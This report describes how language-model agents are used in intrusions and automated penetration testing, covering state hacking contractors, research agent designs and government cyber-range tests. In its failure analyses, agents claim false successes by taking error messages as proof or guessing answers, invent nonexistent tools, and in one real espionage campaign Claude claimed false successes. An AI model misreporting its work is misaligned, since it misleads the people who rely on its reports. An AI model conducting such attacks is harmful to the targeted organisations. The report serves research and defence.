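# Large language models in cyber offense and automated penetration testing, and the threat from state actors

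## What an intrusion involves and where a language model can help

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does there. Criminals break in for money. Governments do it to steal secrets and prepare sabotage, and North Korea also does it for money. The work has always needed skilled people, because an intruder has to study an unfamiliar network, find a weakness, write or adapt software to exploit it, and improvise when something fails. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a growing share of this work because they produce code as readily as prose. The US National Academies concluded in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that recent advances have "substantially expanded" what AI systems can do in finding software flaws, exploiting them and automating operations, but that it is hard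 to measure how far this shifts the balance between attackers and defenders.

Much of the public evidence comes from penetration testing. A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, authorised by its owner, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". *Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the American agency NIST, adds that the assessors typically work "under specific constraints".

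Penetration testers and intruders take much the same technical steps and differ mainly in the constraints they work under. A tester agrees with the owner which machines are out of bounds and when to stop, can call someone if a server crashes, and finishes by writing a report. An intruder has no agreement, must stay unnoticed, sometimes for years, and finishes with stolen files or a hidden way back in. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 81 papers, describes each step as work for specialists, who must also keep in mind everything they have found so far. That makes the work expensive and hard to scale for both testers and intruders.

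### Advice, code and direct execution

A language model can take part in such work to different degrees. It may only give advice, which a person reads and carries out by hand. It may write code, which the person then runs. Or it may carry out the steps directly, issuing commands to other computers and acting on what comes back. To do that, the model has to work as an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and reading the results, to pursue a goal over many steps. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is the harness, which many researchers call a scaffold. PentestGPT, an early research system, could reason about attack strategy, but according to He and colleagues, a human operator had to run the commands and relay the results.

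Real misuse shows how much the harness matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used the model for 16 distinct attack techniques. The account with the highest risk score, which belonged to an espionage operation, used it for 30, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It differed from most of the others because its harness let Claude chain the techniques together on a live network, while they used the model to prepare their tools.

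Anthropic could ban those accounts because they ran on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot cut off an intruder's access and receives no record of the misuse.

### An intrusion at Harbeck Pumps

Security specialists divide an intrusion in several ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, has fourteen headings. Six broader phases are enough here: choosing a target, reconnaissance, initial access, lateral movement, exfiltration and keeping access. The example used here is a foreign intelligence service interested in Harbeck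 Pumps, an invented firm of 400 people that makes control units for water utilities.

Before the service turns to Harbeck, it receives an order from above, perhaps to learn how a neighbouring country runs its water supply. An analyst then compiles a list of suppliers from trade magazines, tender notices and company websites, often in a foreign language. A model can advise the analyst by doing most of the reading and translating and by ranking the candidates. It can also write a program that checks for new tenders, and an agent with a web browser can collect the pages itself. People still give the order. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), handing research to models lets attackers keep their staff for the more strategic parts of a campaign.

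Reconnaissance means learning who works at Harbeck, which software the firm runs and which of its machines face the internet. People used to do this by hand or with scanning programs whose output they had to read. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask models for the staff hierarchies of large companies' finance, security and human resources departments, which once took considerable manual effort to work out. One attacker tried to learn the make and model of a person's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. A model can also write scripts that gather and sort public records, and an agent can probe the exposed machines and choose where to look next. Google's analysts saw a group with suspected links to China use agents this way against a Japanese technology firm.

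Initial access is the first foothold in the network. At Harbeck it might come from a false invoice that a purchasing clerk opens, a password stolen elsewhere, or a flaw in the software staff use to work from home. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the software's maker or have no fix yet. Finding one can take an expert months, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and the need for such effort has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. But intruders can often manage without a zero-day. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, pointed out in War on the Rocks that known exploits can be highly effective for an attacker who understands the target well.

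A model can advise on which published flaws probably affect Harbeck's software, write the invoice in the local language without mistakes, and write or adapt the code that exploits a flaw. An agent can then try the code, read the error and try again. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google's analysts inferred that a model was involved from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model helped, but it is hard to tell from it how much of the work people did.

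The clerk's laptop holds no pump designs, so the intruder has to reach other machines. Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. The intruder has to improvise constantly while mapping an unfamiliar network, collecting passwords, gaining an administrator's rights and avoiding alarms. A model can advise at each obstacle or write a small program to get round it, and an agent can go through the whole cycle without waiting for a person. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied over a year, 574 used Claude to develop tools, chiefly malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Between the first and second half of the year, however, tool development fell by 12 per cent, while attempts to discover accounts on systems already breached rose by 8.9 per cent. The 832 accounts are ones that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail,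 so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general.

Exfiltration, copying data out of the network, requires someone to decide what to take, because Harbeck may hold millions of files and an unusually large transfer can attract notice. Before language models, an intelligence service needed engineers and linguists to go through the material. A model can translate and summarise it, or write the script that packages it for transfer. Rodriguez and colleagues list finding sensitive documents in large data stores among real cases of misuse. In the espionage operation at the top of Guru and colleagues' risk scale, Claude staged and compressed the stolen records, while a human operator directed the final download.

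If the service wants to come back next year, it has to leave a way in that survives password changes and software updates, and replace whatever Harbeck's staff find and remove. This takes steady programming work, and a model probably helps most by writing code. In Anthropic's data, 84.4 per cent of the accounts sought help with evading defences, often by disguising malicious programs. A model can also suggest why a hidden program has stopped working, and an agent could in principle maintain the access by itself. There are few test results on this because, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, evaluators focused mostly on exploiting flaws and often overlooked persistence and evasion.

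Agents have also run several phases of an intrusion in a row. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a team of agents that gathered thousands of credentials in under six hours and did its own troubleshooting. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* lists two cases from July 2026 that went further. One was a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig documented as the first fully autonomous one. The other was an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which an agent system drove "end to end". OpenAI later disclosed that one of its unpublished models was involved, during an internal evaluation. How a government would use such agents depends on its goals.

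### What governments want and who does the work

A state actor is a hacking group that works for a government, or that investigators judge to work for one. That judgement is called attribution, and careful investigators state how confident they are in it. Gabbard (2026), speaking as US Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to break into American networks to collect intelligence, create options for future disruption and make money.

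A spy would want Harbeck's designs and its letters to customers. A military planner would want the firm's trusted connection to the water utilities, which they could leave unused until a crisis and then use to stop the pumps. The planner's aim has real precedents. According to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (February 2024), US officials said that hackers in China's People's Liberation Army had breached about two dozen key American infrastructure entities in a year. The hackers wanted a foothold from which to disrupt power, water, communications and transport. North Korea's hackers might well ignore Harbeck and look for a cryptocurrency exchange. Gabbard said they probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, money that helps pay for the country's strategic weapons.

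All of this takes people with a range of skills. In the book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets sorts the needs of a military cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. People come first because, as American University's review of the book explains, operations can happen only where talented individuals are there to run them. They include linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers as well as technicians. Operations also take time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that states have to plan and synchronise cyber operations well in advance, so human working speed often limits what they achieve. It argued that sufficiently capable AI could remove this limit.

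A leak from a Chinese contractor shows this work in unusual detail, from the years when people did nearly all of it. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 files, images and chat logs from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to Chinese police, intelligence and military bodies. The Day reported that experts judged the files credible. One spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that the company had apparently breached, and the data taken included 95.2 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and 3 terabytes of call logs from a South Korean telephone company. Contracts with the police ranged from $1,400 for a small job to $800,000 for several years' work.

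The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. and International Victims* describes charges brought in March 2025 against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese officials. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon at times had more than 100 employees, worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's two security ministries, and billed them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Private firms gave the ministries extra workers and what the FBI calls "a layer of plausible deniability". The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* links this arrangement to Xi Jinping's policies, which created extra work that state officers apparently came to share with contractors.

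i-Soon's hackers were not always good at their work. Many earned less than $1,000 a month, low pay even in China, and the company continually held hacking competitions to find recruits. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes chats in which employees talked with their bosses about money they had just lost gambling on their phones at work. The company repeatedly failed to get data out of government agencies, and its clients were often unimpressed with what it did deliver. When a security bureau asked what i-Soon had on Hong Kong, an employee suggested emails from Malaysia instead. i-Soon also sold an "Automated Penetration Testing Platform", but the functions that prosecutors describe are sending phishing emails, making malicious files and copying websites, so a person still had to do the thinking.

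Because the pay was so low, a model that merely replaced wages would have saved i-Soon little. Even at the bottom of the price range, one inbox brought in more than ten months of such a hacker's wages. The firm lacked skill and people who could tell valuable data from junk. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more actors mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which means more attacks, faster. Judging by the leaked files, a firm like i-Soon stood to gain most from capability uplift. But the files cover only one contractor, and a self-described whistleblower posted them to expose poor work. The ministries' own officers may be much better.

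### Where the evidence comes from

Leaks of this kind are rare, so most knowledge about AI in state hacking has to come from other sources. Many researchers test models on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles that a player solves by finding a hidden piece of data. He et al. warn that these puzzles tend to overestimate real-world ability. A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence, is closer to a place like Harbeck, but its designers still decide what it contains and whether anyone defends it.

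| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Research systems | How a model and its harness work together, and where they fail | Whether any real attacker uses such a system |
| Controlled tests (puzzles and cyber ranges) | What a model can do under known conditions | Untidy real networks, alert defenders, the price of getting caught |
| Trials on live systems | Performance against real software and real users | How an agent would fare without the owner's permission and limits |
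| Leaked documents | Contracts, prices, staffing and complaints inside the trade | Whatever the leaker lacked or left out, and everything since |
| Company threat reports | Actual misuse of that company's models | Open-weight models, rivals' models and accounts that nobody caught |
| Recovered malware and servers | What attackers built and sometimes which model they used | How much the model contributed, and often who was behind it |
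| Government assessments | Judgements that can draw on secret intelligence | The underlying evidence, which outsiders cannot check |

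## Research systems: how penetration-testing agents work and fail

Outsiders can check research systems more closely than the other kinds of evidence, because the makers publish their designs and often their code and logs. In most of these systems, the model plans a step, issues a command, reads the output and revises its plan, then repeats the cycle. At Harbeck Pumps, the first cycle might find a mail server, the second its software version, and the third a password that works on it.

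A model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Every scan and failed attempt adds to that text. Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* that the agent's decisions get worse as the window fills up with exploration and dead ends. Their remedy is a relay that hands context on so that a long run can continue. Much of the design work since 2023 has dealt with the same problem of what to keep in the window and what to store elsewhere.

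### PentestGPT and its human operator

Gelei Deng and colleagues first tried ordinary chatbots on practice machines, with a person carrying out the suggestions. These attempts failed most often because of lost session context, meaning that the model no longer had an earlier result when it needed it. To address this, they built *PentestGPT* (2023), which split the work among three sessions with a language model. The reasoning session kept a task tree, an outline of what the tester had tried, what the results were and what remained to do. The generation session turned the next task into commands, which a person still had to run, and the parsing session shortened the output.

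He and colleagues reported that the tree raised the number of completed subtasks by 58.6 per cent over GPT-4 alone. But it is unclear how much the operator contributed. Isamu Isozaki and colleagues noted in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) that in one demonstration the developer, not the agent, worked out that a firewall was making a tool fail.

According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the tool's current version needs no operator. It directs a commercial coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, through reconnaissance and exploitation, decides what to try next, and produces a written walkthrough.

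### Planners, executors and shared records

Many newer systems separate planning from execution. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) is the plainest example, with a harness of only 630 lines of code. A planner tracks the overall plan in a task tree, picks the next task and passes it to an executor. The executor is a new model session that issues commands, corrects its own errors and sends back a summary. The harness then discards it and starts another for the next task. This keeps the context short, which reduces cost, and stops one executor's mistakes from carrying over to the next. However, any detail the executor neither summarises nor saves is lost.

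Happe and Cito tested the agent Cochise on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of machines and accounts under common administration. They liken GOAD to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test covers lateral movement but not initial access. They ran it five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. Every run captured at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model captured all three. Claude took over about 38 accounts an hour against Gemini's 16, but cost $21.35 an hour against $1.75.

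Other designs use ordinary program code to control what enters the record. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested an autonomous PentestGPT in which a supervisor model proposes one task and an executor model carries it out. Program code then checks the evidence before it enters a database, accepting an observation only if it matches part of the real output character for character. This prevents the model from adding invented output, though it can still misread real output.

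An agent's record of its attempts can be very small. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o a log of each attempt's number, the command, and whether it worked. The agent succeeded in all five trial runs with this log, in two of five with the full conversation, and in one of five with periodic summaries. It repeated itself much more with the full conversation or the summaries than with the log. Five runs are very few, but keeping more text evidently does not guarantee a better memory.

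Several agents can also work in parallel. In Intentest, a system described in *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents communicate only through a shared graph. Each agent records the facts it has verified and the lead it plans to follow, so that the others can choose different leads. On web-based capture-the-flag tasks, Intentest's success rate was about 44 percentage points higher than that of VulnBot, an earlier multi-agent system. A component that predicts useful next moves from the recorded facts cut the number of rounds on hard tasks by about 48 per cent, but it did not help the system solve any additional tasks.

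Since 2025 some researchers have focused on training the model instead. They reward it for results a program can verify, such as capturing a flag or gaining full control of a machine. He et al. report that models trained this way can find attack strategies missing from human demonstrations. Successful attacks are rare at first, though, so training takes a great many attempts.

### Failures that better models and tools removed

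In February 2026, Deng's group returned to the subject with *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five published systems on 104 web-security tasks. The systems solved between 27 and 39 per cent of the tasks with GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 per cent with GPT-5, so the gap between best and worst narrowed. Many of the designs had been workarounds for small context windows, poor instruction-following and patchy knowledge of security tools, and newer models needed them less.

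The group also read the records of 200 failed attempts. In 42 per cent, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or a piece of technical knowledge, got a tool's syntax wrong or misread its output. Engineering can fix many of these failures. When the researchers gave the old PentestGPT documentation for the missing tools, its score on the web tasks rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

An agent's harness can correct some of the facts its model invents. Li and colleagues found that 16 of the 53 attack modules GPT-4o requested in one set of runs did not exist. Their harness compares each name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the closest match, which corrected 10 of the 16. The full system succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 50 without the name check, 46 without the log, and 38 without either.

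All 70 runs attacked services on one deliberately vulnerable machine, Metasploitable 2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well invent fewer names. Li and colleagues also report that PentestGPT succeeded in only 18.57 per cent of runs on the same services. However, they counted any run with more than three human interventions as a failure, which is a harsh rule for a tool built around a human operator.

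### Failures that remain

In the other 58 per cent of failures that Deng and colleagues reported, agents had adequate tools but used them badly. Some lost passwords they had found earlier. Others committed to one lead too soon, kept scanning without ever attacking, or completed separate stages but failed to connect them. The share of these failures rose with the length of the attack. Better tooling would have resolved 68 per cent of failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but only 21 per cent on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps.

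Deng and colleagues blame agents' failures on their inability to judge whether a lead needs three more steps or thirty. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, estimates a lead's difficulty from four signals: how many steps probably remain, how firm the evidence is, how full the context window is, and how often attempts on the same lead have worked. It combines these into a weighted score. The agent gathers more information when the score is high and attacks when it is low. If the score stays very high after several attempts, the system drops the lead. The model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average but ranked the leads fairly well, so the system uses only their relative size.

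On one practice machine, the old PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password without trying another way in. Version 2 gave up on the password after repeated failures and found another way in. With its best models, it solved up to 91 per cent of the web tasks, took full control of 12 of 13 single machines and captured four of GOAD's five hosts. The researchers also tested the agent with GPT-5.2, adding its components one at a time. Better tools gave the largest gain on the web tasks, from 54 to 68 per cent, but none on GOAD, where the agent still captured two hosts. Adding the planning component raised that to three, and adding memory raised it to four.

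Version 2 failed on the machine that ran a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent dropped the lead after three failed attempts, as its rules required. Its difficulty score could not distinguish a hopeless lead from one that needed a new idea.

Deng and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove such planning failures. Happe and Cito expect harnesses to shrink as models improve, and their own results partly support this. An earlier Cochise compromised at most two GOAD hosts in Deng and colleagues' tests. The 2026 version compromised all three domains in most runs, presumably including the one server that PentestGPT v2 never compromised. The comparison is rough, since the set-ups and measures of success differ. Some structure still seems to help, because a general coding agent with almost no harness got its first exploit to work on GOAD but went no further.

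The most detailed catalogue of failures is in *From Assistant to Agent* by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026). They ran three systems with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on 20 tasks, three times each, and checked all 360 runs by hand. The systems were the original PentestGPT, operated by a person, the autonomous PentestAgent, and EnIGMA, built for capture-the-flag tasks. Every task named the published flaw to exploit, but the best combination of system and model solved only half the tasks in three attempts.

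The systems claimed 132 successes, of which 69 were real. Some systems took an error message as proof that an attack had worked, and others guessed the answer. Anthropic also saw Claude claim false successes in a real espionage campaign. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which each main fault appeared, first for all 291 failed runs and then for each system with the older and the newer model.

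| Fault | All failed runs | PentestGPT | PentestAgent | EnIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not turn the known flaw into a working attack | 80.8 | 62.5 → 62.2 | 88.9 → 92.7 | 91.5 → 89.6 |
| Repeated something that had already failed | 66.7 | 51.8 → 82.2 | 75.9 → 39.0 | 85.1 → 64.6 |
| Relied on software or files that were not there | 56.4 | 26.8 → 28.9 | 79.6 → 61.0 | 74.5 → 68.8 |
| Drifted onto a poor lead | 56.0 | 50.0 → 51.1 | 33.3 → 22.0 | 91.5 → 87.5 |
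| Accepted weak evidence of success | 49.8 | 32.1 → 6.7 | 48.1 → 41.5 | 80.9 → 89.6 |
| Tied the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6 | 55.4 → 46.7 | 40.7 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 29.2 |

With the newer model, GPT-5.1, PentestGPT almost stopped accepting weak evidence, but EnIGMA showed no similar improvement. PentestAgent repeated itself less often and PentestGPT more often. All three still struggled to build a working attack. Because the percentages cover only failed runs, and a stronger model fails less often and on harder tasks, they understate its benefit where the success rate rose. PentestAgent, for example, went from solving 25 per cent of tasks within three attempts to 50 per cent, while EnIGMA stayed at 45 per cent. Some other 2026 experiments used models newer than GPT-5.1, so these results probably understate what the newest agents can do.

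Yu and colleagues recommend better memory, among other things. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by adding a store of everything the agent had already explored to two versions of PentestGPT. The old design used a human typist and ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on university computers, while the autonomous design ran Claude Opus 4.8. The store made no difference to success, and in the old version it nearly tripled the model's thinking time per cycle. But the test was weak, because the autonomous agent never repeated its exploration on these short targets even without the store.

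The runs that stalled suggest a different weakness. On one machine, Kimi found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the decoy text inside the file instead and spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. Lovelace and colleagues also ran the autonomous version three times with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target. Each run used all 60 of its allotted decisions examining the same two services in ever finer detail. The final records of two runs show no exploitation attempts, and the third shows four, none of which gained a foothold. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, so it had not lost its findings, but it kept investigating and did not commit to an attack.

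Memory probably matters most when the planner loses information, as GPT-4o did in Li and colleagues' runs. An agent that keeps its findings but fails to act on them needs better judgement about which lead to pursue.

### Leaked answers and moving parts

Many practice machines have public walkthroughs, which a model may have read in training. Deng et al. and Lovelace et al. both acknowledge that this could inflate their results. He et al. describe a study that tested the same agent on old puzzles and in live competitions. The study found 71 cases in which the agent had recalled the answer, and removing them cut the average success rate by more than a quarter.

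However, recall is not the whole explanation. Between May and August 2025, Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running Claude Opus 4.1, in a live competition on newly released machines. It completed 10 of 13 and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved every easy and medium machine, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the hardest class.

The cause of an improvement is also hard to identify. In Lovelace and colleagues' main comparison, Claude solved all three machines in every run that counted, while Kimi solved one and completed about half the subtasks on the other two. But the harness, the memory and the degree of autonomy changed along with the model, and the researchers say they cannot explain the gap. The comparison does show that a freely available model got this far with no provider to refuse its requests. Restrictions on Claude interrupted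 some of their early runs until Anthropic approved the team's access.

The samples are also often tiny. Lovelace and colleagues ran each condition one to five times. In another study in He and colleagues' survey, five agents each attempted the same scenario 100 times, and their success rates ranged from 25 to 85 per cent, so even the weakest would pass a single trial one time in four.

### How errors add up over a long attack

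Suppose the route from the clerk's laptop at Harbeck Pumps to the pump designs takes 32 steps, and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance of completing all of them is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19, or about 19 per cent.

Now let the agent notice and repair 80 per cent of its errors. Out of every 100 steps five go wrong at first, and it rescues four of them. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.99, and the chain with probability

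0.99³² ≈ 0.72, or about 72 per cent.

The agent is no better at its first try, yet it finishes almost four times as often. The 80 per cent repair rate is assumed. Li and colleagues' name check repaired 62.5 per cent of one kind of error, and at that rate across all errors the agent would finish about 55 per cent of the time. The arithmetic also helps explain why good scores on single stages are a poor guide to success in whole attacks. In one benchmark that He and colleagues describe, agents averaged 0.41 on separate stages, but fully autonomous ones completed fewer than 6 per cent of the attacks from end to end.

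Steps in real runs are not independent, partly because errors cluster. In one run, EnIGMA attributed a flaw to the wrong program and kept probing for that program. In Yu and colleagues' data, 75 per cent of the failed runs that drifted onto a poor lead also repeated failed actions. Their figures imply a rate of about 56 per cent for the failed runs that did not drift.

The simple calculation can be too pessimistic when errors cluster in particular runs. An agent might get 99 per cent of steps right in four runs out of five, but start the fifth with a wrong idea and get only 79 per cent right. Its average is still 95 per cent, but it completes about 58 per cent of its attacks, instead of the 19 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly, because most of its errors fall in runs that would fail anyway. A network with several routes to the same files also improves the odds, since one failed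 step need not end the attack.

Other departures from independence lower the chance of success further. The odds for each step can fall as a run goes on. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy of 94 per cent with the context window 40 per cent full, 78 per cent at 60 per cent full and 61 per cent at 80 per cent full. An agent must also notice an error to recover from it, and nearly half the successes that Yu and colleagues' agents claimed were false. Some errors cannot be repaired. Happe and Cito point out that a wrong move can crash the target, lock an account or set off an alarm.

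Rerunning an agent helps less than its single-run success rate suggests. PentestAgent with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31.7 per cent of single runs. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve about 68 per cent of the tasks, but they solved 50 per cent. Part of the gap arises because some tasks are harder than others. But agents also returned to the same dead ends in later runs, in 35.7 per cent of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined. Since each run started independently, this may reflect fixed tendencies in the model as much as poor memory. An attacker who reruns the same agent may therefore gain less than one who changes the model or has a person choose a different lead.

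## Controlled tests on set tasks and simulated networks

The research systems described so far had different targets, budgets and rules for success, so their scores are a poor guide to how fast models are improving. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that takes professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

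### Tasks from beginner to expert level

AISI's narrow suite has 96 self-contained tasks. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target, for example by working out what a program does without its source code, or by attacking a website or faulty cryptography. At Harbeck Pumps, one task might correspond to breaking one program on one server.

For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of the tasks, which it sorts by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts. Another 25 are for apprentices with about one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. In these comparisons, a model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to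 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 per cent of the time, with a higher limit of 50 million tokens.

### How AISI computes a cyber time horizon

A model's success rate depends on how many hard tasks the suite contains, so AISI also calculates a cyber time horizon. This is the length of security task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method.

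AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the suite with the cap of 2.5 million tokens and uses its success rates on shorter and longer tasks to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time. Sonnet 4.5 could also solve some tasks that take an expert an hour, but less reliably. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

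AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

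At the newer rate a year contains 12 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.55 doublings. A horizon of 16 minutes would therefore grow within a year to

16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes.

After a year at the older rate, the horizon would be only about 45 minutes. Leaving any one model out of the newer estimate still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the horizon after a year between about 84 and 122 minutes. Results from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

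The human times are less certain. Other experts might have worked faster or slower, and AISI has few timings for the longest tasks. If every task took half as long as AISI estimates, all the horizons would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors mainly in the long tasks would also distort the trend, and these tasks matter most for the newest models.

### Why newer models outran the measure

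To locate the 80 per cent point, AISI needs tasks that a model often fails. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. The results therefore gave little indication of the task length at which either model becomes unreliable.

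The token cap lowers the scores. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the cap and a simple harness so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that both make its results understate what a model can do. In its range tests, AISI allows 40 times as many tokens, and models' results were still improving at that limit.

The jump is clearly large, even without an exact horizon. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview only about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best models of its time on cyber tasks, which exaggerates the contrast, but that lag was too small to explain the 16-month difference. In May 2026, AISI could not yet tell whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the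 start of a faster trend.

### The Last Ones

AISI's ranges test whether a model can link many such skills together. The security firm SpecterOps designed and built them, according to an AISI statement in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The attack route has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI thinks a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test how an intruder gets in.

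Most of the newer models got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished the attack, completing 16 steps on average. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It did so in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete runs. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than a typical run by Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete runs.

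Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. AISI noted that later versions of one model can change its assessment of what the most capable models can do, even without a new release.

Small gains in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps, as in the earlier calculation for Harbeck Pumps. On the same assumptions, an agent must get each step right about 96 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its runs, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish 60 per cent. This may be why a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often within a few months.

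### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is a range focused on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It is closer to what a military planner would want from Harbeck's customers, the water utilities. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

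The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten runs. AISI described both ranges as small and undefended. Neither had security staff or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On this evidence, AISI had said in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. By May, models had completed both ranges, and AISI needed harder ones.

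### Zero Energy

AISI, again working with SpecterOps, spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The range was built to test whether a model could find an attack path by itself in a network where nobody had planted one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Experts reviewed the design for weaknesses before the test. The NCSC took part in this review, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

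The defences resembled those of a fairly careful company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered Windows environments, for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. Staff accounts used single sign-on, which provides one login for several services, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. The machines also ran endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity.

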